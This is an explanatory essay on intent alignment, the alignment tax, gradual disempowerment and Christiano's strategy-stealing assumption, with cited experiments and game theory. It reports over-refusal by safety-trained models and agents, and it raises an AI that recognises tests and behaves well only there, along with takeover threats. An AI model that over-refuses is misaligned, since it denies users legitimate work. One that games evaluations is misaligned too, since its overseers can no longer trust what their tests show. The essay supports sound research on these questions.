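# Competitiveness and the strategy-stealing assumption as conditions for solved intent alignment

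## What it would mean to call intent alignment solved

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the ends people have in mind for them. Researchers worry about systems more capable than the people who build them, because such a system could do great harm if it had the wrong aim, and people might be unable to stop it. They use the word "alignment" in several senses, some broad enough to cover everything a good future would require. Intent alignment is a much narrower sense that comes from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he described it as the property that an AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". The person or group an AI acts for is its principal, and an AI that works towards something other than what its principal wants is misaligned. Christiano's stock example is an AI that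 wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants to flourish.

Christiano began to use the word this way in 2017. In April 2018 he explained the definition using the example of a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. Such an assistant can misread an instruction or overlook a side effect and still be aligned, because the word describes the assistant's motives, not their knowledge or skill. If the employer prefers oranges but the assistant buys apples, believing the employer likes them, Christiano would call the assistant aligned but mistaken. An aligned assistant would also consider whether to ask first, based on how much the choice matters and how annoying the question would be. Christiano also allows that an aligned AI might accidentally build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one.

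Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise. Engineers cannot infer a system's motives from the objective they trained it on. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to maximise their number of descendants. "What the principal wants" is even harder to define. Some researchers also complained that so narrow a definition draws attention away from urgent problems, such as helping people work out what they value or protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. Christiano answered that these are different problems, which he wanted to be able to discuss separately.

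Christiano's definition of intent alignment also allows a loyal assistant to be slow, expensive or both. It doesn't require power either. An AI whose principal has few resources and strong scruples is still aligned if that principal fails. Christiano knew this, and treated competitiveness as a further requirement. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, he remarks that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, and that the only question is how much they have to sacrifice to do it.

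### Why loyal systems might not be enough

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI takes over work that people used to do, with no coordinated seizure of power at any point. This danger differs from that of a single AI turning on its makers, for which a loyal AI would seem to be most of the solution.

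They first ask why large institutions have served human interests as well as they have. One reason is explicit control, since citizens can vote and customers can take their money elsewhere. Another, they argue, is that institutions could not run without people. A government that lives on taxes from wages needs a population fit and willing to work, so it has a reason to keep that population educated and reasonably content, whatever officials feel about doing so. AI removes that need, so a state that draws most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. The same AI also gives the state new ways to influence what citizens believe and do.

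Competition then makes the change hard to refuse. A company that keeps people involved just to keep them involved has higher costs, and companies that don't will displace it. This is a form of selection pressure, in which whatever grows fastest tends to gain share, whether or not anyone intends it. People also can't easily use one institution to hold back another. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but the companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

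No AI disobeys anyone in this story. Principals under pressure ask their systems to cut costs or win the next contract, and each system might do exactly that. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. They think the loss could be permanent and could plausibly end in extinction, because people need a good deal of land, energy and food to live well and would no longer have the means to claim them.

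The gradual disempowerment argument is about how institutions work and is not based on experiments. A version appeared in the position paper track of the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. People disagree about whether solving alignment would remove the danger, and much of the disagreement depends on what they mean by "solved".

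### Three bars

Calling intent alignment solved could mean at least three things, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Two haulage firms of the same size, Alder and Birch, work in the same region, and each has put an AI manager in charge of pricing, routes and hiring. Alder's owners insist on an aligned manager, while Birch's owners bought whichever one performed best.

**Bar (a) is that some aligned system can be built.** Alder's manager really tries to do what the owners want, but the only known way to align it makes it slow. It takes a day to prepare a quote that Birch's manager sends within the hour, so customers who cannot wait go to Birch. Alder's loss is an example of the alignment tax, which is whatever a principal loses in capability, speed, money or time by using an aligned system instead of the best unaligned alternative.

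The tax can be one-time or recurring. If the aligned manager came on the market six months late but has been as quick as Birch's ever since, the tax is one-time, and Alder lost customers only during those months. If the manager is slower every day, the tax is recurring, and it lowers Alder's growth rate for as long as the competition lasts. The growth gap is the difference between the rates at which the two firms' influence grows, and its effect compounds over time.

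**Bar (b): the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned alternative and costs no more.** Now Alder's manager quotes as fast as Birch's and costs the same to run. Christiano asks for something close to this in *Desiderata for AI alignment*. Ideally, he writes, people could build benign systems as efficient and capable as the best AI they could build by any means. Aligning them would take no extra engineering for each new field of use and little extra data or computation, and developers would not have to give up techniques that work.

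He would count a method a success if its cost were sublinear, even if it were not zero. Sublinear means that the fraction of resources spent on alignment approaches zero as systems become more powerful. If a developer spends *R* in total and *c*(*R*) of that on alignment, then *c*(*R*)/*R* should approach zero as *R* grows. For example, a cost equal to the square root of the budget would meet this standard, because the fraction would fall from a tenth when the budget is 100 units to a hundredth when it is 10,000. A flat ten per cent would fail because the fraction never shrinks, even if it seemed affordable at first.

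Christiano gives two reasons for setting the bar so high. First, it is easy to see that a method which forbids some useful technique is uncompetitive, but very hard to say by how much, so people who settle for "probably competitive enough" are likely to fool themselves. Second, nobody can safely adopt a less competitive method alone, because by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could in principle prevent this, but he expects it to be difficult to enforce at home and harder to enforce between countries, since a country that holds back its AI industry may be overtaken by a less prudent one. He does think society will be able and willing to give up some efficiency for alignment, but coordination becomes harder the more it has to give up.

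**Bar (c): the principals can also do anything that unaligned systems or less scrupulous actors can do.** Alder's manager is still as fast as Birch's and costs no more to run. But Birch's manager hides brake faults from inspectors and uses threats to hold down drivers' pay, and nobody at Birch reads its decisions before they take effect. Alder's owners forbid lies and threats. They also meet every Monday and can overrule the manager, which helps them do so. (Researchers use "corrigibility" for this disposition to accept and assist correction by one's principals.) Alder still loses contracts, because Birch charges less and can act on a Sunday without waiting for a Monday meeting.

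A better-aligned manager would not help Alder, since the present one already does everything the owners want. Alder is behind because of its owners' choices, most of which we would applaud. Birch represents a less scrupulous actor, meaning a competitor, human or AI, that is willing to use means others refuse.

Competitiveness is the degree to which an aligned system and its principals can match what unaligned systems or less scrupulous actors achieve. "Can" here has to cover what the principals are willing to do as well as what they and the system are able to do. Alder's owners could hide brake faults by telling the manager to lie, but they never will, so the contracts go to Birch just as they would if the manager were incapable of lying.

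Much of the optimism about bar (c) rests on the strategy-stealing assumption, which also comes from Christiano. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them similar flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power whose final use can be decided later, such as money, land or computing hardware. If the assumption holds, people with good AI can copy whatever strategies work and decide later how to use the influence they gain.

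### Which bar people have in mind

People use "solved" for different bars, sometimes within one conversation. In 2018, Christiano said he would call the alignment problem solved if people built an AI that related to its operator the way the willing assistant relates to an employer. That is bar (a), and he treated competitiveness as a separate goal.

In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one participant took "alignment is solved" to mean that AI systems "can be trivially intent aligned". "Trivially" suggests that aligning a system would take little effort, which sounds like bar (b), but he also described trade-offs that would remain. An aligned system might offer to build its principals a successor that has only a 90% chance of being aligned but will win if it is, and they may well accept. He also expected that checking whether a system is aligned would remain very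 expensive, so people who shipped as soon as a system seemed fine would get ahead of those who checked carefully. If he is right, the alignment tax could come entirely from verifying that a system is aligned, even if aligning it took no extra effort.

Another participant doubted that gradual disempowerment was plausible once alignment was solved, by which he meant solved without substantial additional costs. A third defended the paper's thesis under the ordinary meaning of "aligned", roughly that a system does what its developer wants and approves. He conceded that the thesis would look different if "aligned" meant that AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want after long reflection. Part of the disagreement among the three came from using the same word while picturing different worlds.

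Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from advanced AI, is more explicit than most about what a solution requires. In his August 2024 notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he splits any AI safety goal into six components. The first three are what the system is capable of, what it must not do, and what work people can actually get out of it (elicitation). The fourth is how the techniques for making the system compare with other ways of making one of similar ability (competitiveness). The last two are how sure one wants to be that the goal has been met (verification) and that the techniques would work on more capable models (scaling).

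Carlsmith would count the problem as solved if people had superintelligent AI agents (vastly better than humans at every kind of thinking) that take no part in a hostile takeover, and could get a good part of the main benefits of such agents. The word "main" leaves some slack, and he would accept systems that run 10% slower. He does not strictly require verification or scaling. On competitiveness, he asks only that the techniques be good enough that no other actor causes an AI takeover by building less safe systems. How good they must be depends on who else is in the race. Even a small competitive disadvantage from using them could be fatal if a reckless developer is a month behind, whereas a large one might do no harm if the only developers are a handful of cautious ones.

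In a later essay that revises the notes, Carlsmith calls the strict standard "fully competitive safety" and the lenient one "adequately competitive safety." Fully competitive safety would let a developer safely scale up to the most powerful AI physically possible while keeping pace with extremely incautious rivals, which requires an alignment tax close to zero. Adequately competitive safety requires a tax low enough, given the actual competition, that no loss of control results. He thinks the second is enough. Nearly everyone has a reason to avoid losing control of their own AI systems, so a reckless developer might slow down if others supplied better information about the risk or shared techniques that make caution easier.

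That point is fair for takeover but doesn't fit the haulage firms well. Birch's manager obeys its owners and they are making money, so they are not running a risk they have failed to notice. Carlsmith's definition of "loss of control" excludes cases like theirs. It covers AIs becoming dominant through behaviour that neither their users nor their designers intended, but not power that people hand over voluntarily, though he adds that the result can still be bad. He also says that solving the problem in his sense is not enough, especially under continuing competitive pressure. The actor who solves it may by then hold too small a share of power, or may have a solution that cannot keep up in a race still under way.

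His standard of adequacy fits the danger he has in view, but gradual disempowerment needs its own standard. A solution that only reaches bar (a) may leave Alder's owners with a loyal manager and a shrinking firm. Bar (b) keeps them level with Birch until Birch does something they are unwilling to do. Bar (c) lets them keep their position even then, but no AI has as its principals the drivers and clerks whose jobs went to the two managers, and Kulveit and colleagues were worried that people like them would no longer be needed. This leaves open whether any of the three bars would stop gradual disempowerment.

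## The alignment tax and how it changes shares of influence

Alder's firm lost customers because its manager was slow. Whether bar (a) is good enough depends on how many customers it lost, and for how long. A firm can get through one bad year, but it probably can't survive decades of growing a little more slowly than its rival. Whether an alignment tax is more like the bad year or the decades of slower growth depends a good deal on its source.

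### Where the tax comes from

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, sorts alignment taxes into three kinds. Performance taxes are losses of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. Development taxes are the money, computing power and researchers' time that go into aligning a model. Time-to-deployment taxes are the months it takes to make a capable model aligned enough to release. Some of these taxes occur only once while others recur every day, so it helps to divide them further.

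Part of the alignment tax is the cost of research before a model is released. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He thinks a model ten times larger or smaller would have needed similar effort. A method that worked on every later model would make the research a one-time tax. But Leike expects that more capable models will at some point need different techniques, and developers who have to invent new ones for each generation pay the tax each time.

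Delay can also be a one-time or a recurring tax. Aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, and Leike writes that the company could later produce a pretty good model in three because it could reuse code and data. A developer that stays three months behind loses ground only once. But if those three months also delay the start of the next model, the developer falls further behind with every generation.

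Safety training can also leave a model less capable. Leike suggests measuring this loss by the extra computing a developer needs to make up for it. If the aligned model can match the unaligned one only by answering every question twice and keeping the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 1.3 times the computing, so the tax is 30%. (Leike wrote 40%, and a commenter corrected him.) The developer needs this extra computing for as long as the model is in use.

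Checks on a working system also add to its running costs. If a monitoring model costs a twentieth as much to run as the system it monitors, each answer becomes 5% more expensive. Human approval adds delay, which takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes a week to do a job and a person takes a day to approve the result. If a later AI does the job in 0.7 days and the person still needs a day, approval takes up more than half of the total time.

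Refusing some uses can also add to the alignment tax. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that blocked some legitimate requests. Leike notes that its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and found more users, although he warns that the products differed in other ways. Some refusals are mistakes that better training could remove. Others follow from what the principals value, such as refusing to tell the lies that Alder's owners forbid, and a later section discusses these.

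Assurance takes testing even when a system is perfectly aligned, so its contribution to the alignment tax is easy to overlook. To be 95% confident that a system misbehaves in fewer than one case in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent cases in a row without a failure, even if the system is flawless. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use, which is one of the things people most want to find out. Owners who can't tell whether the system managing their company is aligned may therefore limit what it does and lose business, even if it was trustworthy from the start.

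### What a growth gap does to shares

Suppose that one group competing for influence uses aligned systems and everyone else uses whatever performs best. Let the odds, *O*, be the aligned group's influence divided by the other group's. If the aligned group has 99% of all influence, its odds are 99 to 1.

If the others' influence grows at a rate *g* per year and the aligned group's grows at *g* − *t*, then *t* is the growth gap. After *T* years the others' influence is exp(*gT*) times what it was, and the aligned group's is exp((*g* − *t*)*T*) times what it was. Dividing the second by the first removes *g*, which leaves:

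odds after *T* years = *O* × exp(−*tT*)

A group's share equals its odds divided by one plus its odds. The two groups have equal shares when the odds reach 1, after ln(*O*)/*t* years. If a group starts with 99%, *O* is 99 and ln(*O*) is about 4.6, so a gap *t* of 0.1 (roughly ten percentage points of growth a year) makes the shares equal after about 46 years.

| Growth gap per year | Years until a 99% share falls to 90% | to 50% | to 10% |
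|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 240 | 460 | 679 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

A one-time tax does far less damage than a lasting gap in growth rates. If the aligned group loses 30% of its influence at once and then grows as fast as everyone else, its odds fall from 99 to 69.3 and its share falls from 99% to about 98.6%. A growth-rate gap of 0.1 reduces its share by the same amount in under four years and then keeps reducing it.

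The decline is hard to notice at first. At a gap of 0.1, the aligned group still has 97% of all influence after ten years and 93% after twenty. Starting with 99.9% instead of 99% delays parity by about 23 years at that gap, whereas halving the gap delays it by 46. Any recurring tax, however small, eventually overcomes any lead if it lasts. But this can take a very long time. At a gap of 0.01, parity takes 460 years, and a good deal could happen before then to end the competition. People disagree about whether the tax would last that long, a dispute that belongs with the later discussion of how competition selects.

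Faster growth in the whole economy makes no difference by itself, because *g* drops out of the formula, but it matters if the gap between the groups' growth rates widens with it. Suppose growth depends on how much each group reinvests, and the aligned group has to divert a tenth of that money to alignment. Its growth rate is then nine tenths of its rivals', and the gap is 0.1 × *g*. Parity takes about 1,530 years with growth of 0.03 a year, 153 years with growth of 0.3, and 15 years with growth of 3. The rivals' influence doubles about 66 times before parity in all three cases, but the doublings happen sooner when growth is faster. Fast growth also makes a single delay more damaging. A group that launches six months late loses about 1.5% of its influence at a growth rate of 0.03 and 78% at a growth rate of 3.

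A recurring tax can also fade. Christiano's demand that the fraction spent on alignment should approach zero makes sense in this light. Take the square-root cost from the previous section, starting from a budget of 100 units. If the gap is the growth rate times the fraction spent, then adding up the gap over all future years gives roughly

∫ *R*<sup>−3/2</sup> d*R* from 100 to infinity = 0.2

and exp(−0.2) is about 0.82. The group ends up with odds a little under a fifth lower than if alignment had been free, so this recurring tax does no more harm than a modest one-time tax. Approaching zero isn't quite enough to guarantee that result. If the fraction falls only as fast as one over the logarithm of the budget, the odds still sink towards zero, although extremely slowly.

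The formula leaves out a lot. It assumes that membership of the two groups is fixed, but people who see aligned firms losing might switch to the other side, which would speed up the decline. It also ignores what a group could do to its rivals while it still has a large majority. The formula does make clear, though, that *t* is the quantity to measure.

### Early measurements

Researchers mostly measure the change in test scores instead. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the alignment tax is a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax, as the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry explains. One is to get people to accept it, by persuasion or coordination, and the other is to reduce it. Most of the experiments are attempts to reduce it.

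The early results were encouraging, at least for large models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a very mild intervention, a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Their models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the small models clearly worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, it lowered performance slightly, by an amount that hardly depended on model size. Askell and colleagues caution that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

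In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF to make InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The trained models did worse than GPT-3 at translating French to English, on two reading-comprehension tests and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense completion. When the researchers mixed some of the original training text back in, the drops in performance shrank on every test and the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed on reading comprehension and translation. The RLHF run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 (a petaflop/s-day is a day's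 work at a thousand trillion operations a second). The researchers were pleased that the figure was so low, because they feared that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern by model size as Askell's team. Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven standard tests of knowledge and language. Small models suffered what they call severe alignment taxes. RLHF improved the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained only the question, and left them level when it also contained a few worked examples. It also made models that already specialised in code better at programming. For large models, their answer to whether alignment training compromises capabilities is "an almost-categorical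 no". They add in a footnote that researchers who work only on small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that the tax rose as models earned higher rewards in RLHF. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF, one of the simplest remedies it compares, gave the best trade-off between reward and tax.

### Reasoning models

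The question reopened in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two sets of responses, DirectRefusal, in which a short fixed thought leads to a refusal, and SafeChain, which has long chains of thought. They measured each model's accuracy on competition mathematics, a second set of mathematics problems and PhD-level science questions, and then gave it 1,000 new harmful prompts.

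| Version of the model | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal training nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than it had been before it was trained to reason. The safety training took only ten minutes on eight processors. The development tax was close to zero while the performance tax was very large, which is a good reason not to treat the alignment tax as a single number.

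Results on two other reasoning models were mixed. One, trained by DeepSeek, lost only one point on the science questions with SafeChain, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other, LIMO32B, lost eight points, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost little reasoning ability because a related model had written the SafeChain responses, so they resembled its own output. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests that idea by rewriting safety examples to resemble what the model being trained would produce. It reports that, compared with ordinary training on the original examples, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and 21.2% for another dataset, without reducing safety. The further the examples were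 from the model's own style, the more reasoning ability it lost. If that holds up, much of the loss reported in *Safety Tax* came from training data that was poorly matched to the model.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, go further and claim to eliminate the tax. Each training step has a safety gradient, the direction of change that most improves the model's safety score, and a reasoning gradient, which does the same for reasoning. Call them *s* and *r*. When the two partly oppose each other, the method removes from *s* the part that works against *r*:

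*s*′ = *s* − (⟨*s*, *r*⟩ / ‖*r*‖²) *r*, whenever ⟨*s*, *r*⟩ is negative

Here ⟨*s*, *r*⟩ is the inner product, which is negative when the directions conflict. For very small steps, the corrected change can't harm reasoning. Real steps are larger and can do harm, but Sun and colleagues prove that the damage grows no faster than the square of the step size. The proof covers only reasoning as measured by the training tasks, so other abilities could still be harmed.

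The averages support the claim fairly well. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the safety average rose from 65.8 to 94.3, and the average over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 73.35 to 73.84. Some individual scores fell, however. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8 to 33.7 on one coding test, though its overall average barely changed. Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In their main comparison, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

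Refusals are a bigger problem for the claim. Safety training raised the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the 7-billion-parameter model refused from 4.7% to 47.7%. Extra training on harmless examples brought this down to 22.3%, but also lowered the safety average by about three points. Ordinary users make fewer such borderline requests than these tests contain, so they would meet fewer refusals. Still, refusing legitimate questions is part of the alignment tax, and mathematics scores don't measure it.

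Who measures the tax also matters. *AlphaAlign* (2025) presents a rival method and reports that it maintains or improves a model's usefulness. When Sun and colleagues applied that method to their 14-billion-parameter model, the general average dropped from 73.35 to 64.36. The models and tests differ, and researchers have little reason to optimize a competitor's method, so neither result settles whether the method avoids the tax. A claim to have removed the tax deserves more trust once researchers with no method of their own have replicated it.

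Nearly all of this work trains a model to refuse harmful requests, which is not the same as intent alignment. Refusing a bomb-maker may be what the principal wants if the principal is the developer, but it is the opposite of what the principal wants if the principal is the user. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come closer to intent alignment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and made about 1% of the training text synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. The models then answered questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the AI's own values. Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions whose topics the synthetic documents had not covered. Across seven capability tests, the average loss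 was at most four percentage points. That loss is small for such a large change in the models' answers, although choosing the aligned action in a written question is very different from taking it.

### Agents

Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as calling software tools, to finish a task. Refusing too readily can make them useless. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after a form of safety training called AgentAlign, the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 64% to 17% on tool-use tasks that take several turns, and from 85.6% to 64.8% on a second tool-use test. The original AgentAlign paper had reported very little loss, but it used an easier test. The later tests required the agent to make the right calls and checked the result. An earlier paper, *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), found that its safety-trained agents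 stayed reasonably good at standard tool-use tests and beat agents without that training on the paper's own test. So the size of the loss depends heavily on the training method and on how demanding the test is.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) disputes that there is a trade-off between safety and competence, and calls the alignment tax for agents "an artifact, not a price." It argues that the usual scoring counts a refusal as safe, so an agent that refuses everything looks very safe and very incompetent, and researchers read this as a conflict between the two. A safe agent would normally do the task while staying within its authority, for instance by deleting only the file it is allowed to delete. Refusal-based scores also miss agents that finish the job by taking more authority than they need.

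This is a good objection to many of the scores, but it doesn't explain the collapse of Qwen3-4B, which failed at harmless tasks it used to complete. That model had apparently learned to avoid using tools, though, so its failure fits the view that refusal is the wrong thing to teach an agent.

Comparisons between different models can understate the alignment tax or even make it look negative. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran 2,688 test episodes and found that models which resisted attacks better also completed more of their tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.853 between successful attacks and completion. The correlation can't show what any one model lost through safety training, because a better model may be better at both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety, usefulness and people's preferences together, without assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

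### From test scores to influence

These numbers measure drops in level, such as four points lost on a test, not gaps in growth rate. The effect on growth depends on whether the losses compound. If the developer trains the next model from scratch and it also loses four points, the developer stays four points behind. If the weaker model also does weaker research on its successor, the losses compound, and Leike warns that this could happen from one generation to the next.

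Test scores are also a poor guide to what people will pay for. In the InstructGPT experiments, people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The training made the answers more appealing to customers, even if it lowered reading-comprehension scores. Ouyang and colleagues remark that public language tests don't reflect how people use their models. The baseline can be misleading too, because safety researchers compare a model with itself before safety training, while a less scrupulous rival might instead sell a model trained to be just as helpful but not to refuse requests.

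A small loss in performance can also greatly reduce influence. Leike thinks a performance tax of even 10% might be prohibitive where companies sell access to similar models, because customers can easily switch. In other settings, even an enormous tax might do no harm. Suppose AI systems do the alignment research for the next generation of models, and this would take 1% of the development budget without a tax. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, but these systems have no customers to lose. The same system could therefore have a large growth gap in one line of work and none in another.

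Bai and colleagues found that the tax shrank as models grew, but this trend may not hold for far more capable systems. They warned about generalising from small models to large ones, and the same warning applies to generalising from present models to future ones. The early experiments also relied on people who could tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike expects that once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, developers will need AI systems to help with the evaluation, and the tools to do this well were still in development when he wrote. Nobody has measured how much finished tools would cost to build and run, or how much they would reduce a model's capability.

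Low taxes on present models therefore don't establish what Carlsmith calls scaling in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* The reasoning and agent experiments mostly count refusals, and a system clever enough to recognise a test could refuse every harmful request in it while pursuing some other aim elsewhere. If a low-tax method stopped working on such systems, we couldn't use its tax to estimate the tax of its replacement.

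## The strategy-stealing argument and its premises

If the growth gap is zero, a group that starts with 99% of all influence keeps 99% for as long as the competition lasts. But rivals with different aims and different machines would presumably grow in different ways, so equal growth rates would be quite a coincidence. The strategy-stealing argument, named after an older argument about board games, gives a reason why the rates might be equal anyway. Whatever a few unaligned systems do to gain influence, a much larger group of people with good AI could also do, so the few shouldn't be able to pull ahead.

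### The board-game argument

In noughts and crosses, two players take turns marking squares on a grid of nine, and the first to get three in a row wins. Apart from who goes first, the rules treat both players alike, and an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who has it. In any game with these two properties, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, meaning a set of replies that wins whatever the first player does.

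To see why, suppose the second player did have one. The first player could then do the following:

1. Mark any square, and from then on ignore it and act as if the opponent had started.
2. Answer each of the opponent's moves with the reply that the winning strategy prescribes.
3. If the strategy ever calls for a square they have already marked, mark any free square instead, since an extra mark never hurts.

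The first player would be certain to win this way. But we supposed that the second player was certain to win, and they can't both win. So the second player has no winning strategy, and the first player can always get at least a draw.

The proof needs both conditions. In chess, a player sometimes reaches a position where every legal move makes things worse, so an extra move can hurt and the argument doesn't apply. In Go, the second player usually gets bonus points to make up for going second, which removes the symmetry.

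In the proof, the first player "steals" a strategy by using one that the second player could have used, without having watched it being played. This differs from copying an opponent's moves, which is a poor way to play most games because the imitator is always one move behind. The proof establishes only that a good enough strategy exists, so the first player can't learn from it how to play.

### Taylor's theorems

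Many players compete for influence over the future. They act at the same time, and they usually end up with more or less influence instead of winning or losing outright. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, studied games of this kind in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Each of *n* players chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. The shares are never negative and always add up to one, hence "unit-sum". They can also depend on *x*, a fact about the world that the players don't know. The game is symmetric if swapping the players' actions swaps their shares in the same way, so a player's share doesn't depend on who the player is. Players can form coalitions, which choose a joint policy for their members. A policy can involve chance, such as tossing a coin to choose between two actions.

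Taylor's Theorem 1 states that for any number of players and any ε greater than zero, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition with more than half the players can get an expected share of at least 1 − ε. She proves it with a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to *m*, and those who picked the most popular number divide the prize equally. A majority coalition draws a number at random and has all its members pick it, which makes it the most popular. Each outsider has one chance in *m* of picking it too, so the outsiders together can expect at most 1/*m* of the prize. If *m* is 1,000, a coalition of 51 players out of 100 can expect at least 99.9%. Taylor concludes that she can't design good general strategies for minorities, and turns to majorities.

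Theorem 2 covers every symmetric unit-sum game. Suppose a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number, and knows the other players' policies. Taylor proves that some policy then gives the coalition an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever *x* is.

The simplest case has 100 equal players, of whom 99 form a coalition. Each of the 99 copies the policy of the hundredth player. If the policy calls for a coin toss, each player tosses its own coin. All 100 players now have the same policy in a game that treats them alike, so their expected shares are equal. The shares add up to 100%, so each player expects 1% and the coalition expects 99%. If there are ten outsiders and they act together, the coalition can expect 90% by dividing into nine groups of ten, each of which copies the outsiders.

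These are expected shares. In a game where one player will take everything, the coalition has a 99% chance of winning the whole prize and a 1% chance of getting nothing. But the coalition doesn't need to know anything about *x*. Suppose only one of several technologies will be worth owning, and the hundredth player has bet on the right one, through insight or luck. The 99 have copied the bet, so they benefit just as much.

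The guarantee is weaker when the coalition does not divide evenly. If 60 players face 40, they can form only one group of 40, with 20 left over, so *k* is 2 and the guarantee is half the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that the extra 20 players may add nothing. In one example, five players each put a coin on the table and choose red or blue, and whoever chose the less popular colour divides the five coins. Two players agree to choose different colours. If the other three all choose blue, the pair's red player takes all five coins. The three do best by splitting two and one, so that the less popular colour has one player from each side, who each get 2.5 coins. Three fifths of the players therefore get half the prize, even if they see the pair's choices before making their own.

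Taylor also considered spying, since a small group can probably keep secrets better than a large one. In the number-picking game, a single leak of the chosen number could ruin the majority's plan. Copying is safer because the majority's groups act independently, so players need to share a secret, such as the result of a coin toss, only within a group no larger than the rival coalition.

She agreed with a commenter that Theorem 2 gives a majority no more than its proportional share. A majority might do better by using its size to stop the minority instead of copying it, a possibility discussed in a later section.

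### Christiano's assumption

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this reasoning to AI. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans could divide into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, they should end up with 99% of the influence in the long run. This conclusion depends on the strategy-stealing assumption that each group can gain about as much flexible influence as the AI, whatever strategy the AI uses.

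The influence has to be flexible because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants paperclips can start building paperclip factories at any time. The assumption is therefore mostly about gathering resources, where an unaligned AI's strategy looks easiest to copy. An aligned AI can run the same kind of business as an unaligned one and differ only in who receives the profits.

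Some strategies work by helping others who share one's values, for instance by hiring them or voting for them. A group can copy these only if its own values are at least as common as its rival's. A majority can find as many allies as a minority can, but a minority that tries to help as many allies as the majority does will soon run out of them. Christiano therefore holds that majorities can steal strategies from minorities, but not the other way round. Taylor's number-picking game is an extreme case, because the majority's strategy there works only for a group that is already the largest.

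Christiano also argues that the total people can compete for in the future is roughly fixed. What people can eventually achieve depends mostly on how much matter and energy they can reach, which our present decisions hardly affect. Expanding into space sooner would secure a little more, but our decisions change the date of expansion only by decades, while the relevant astronomical changes take many millions of years. So he thinks our present decisions mostly affect whose preferences carry weight, unless they lead to extinction.

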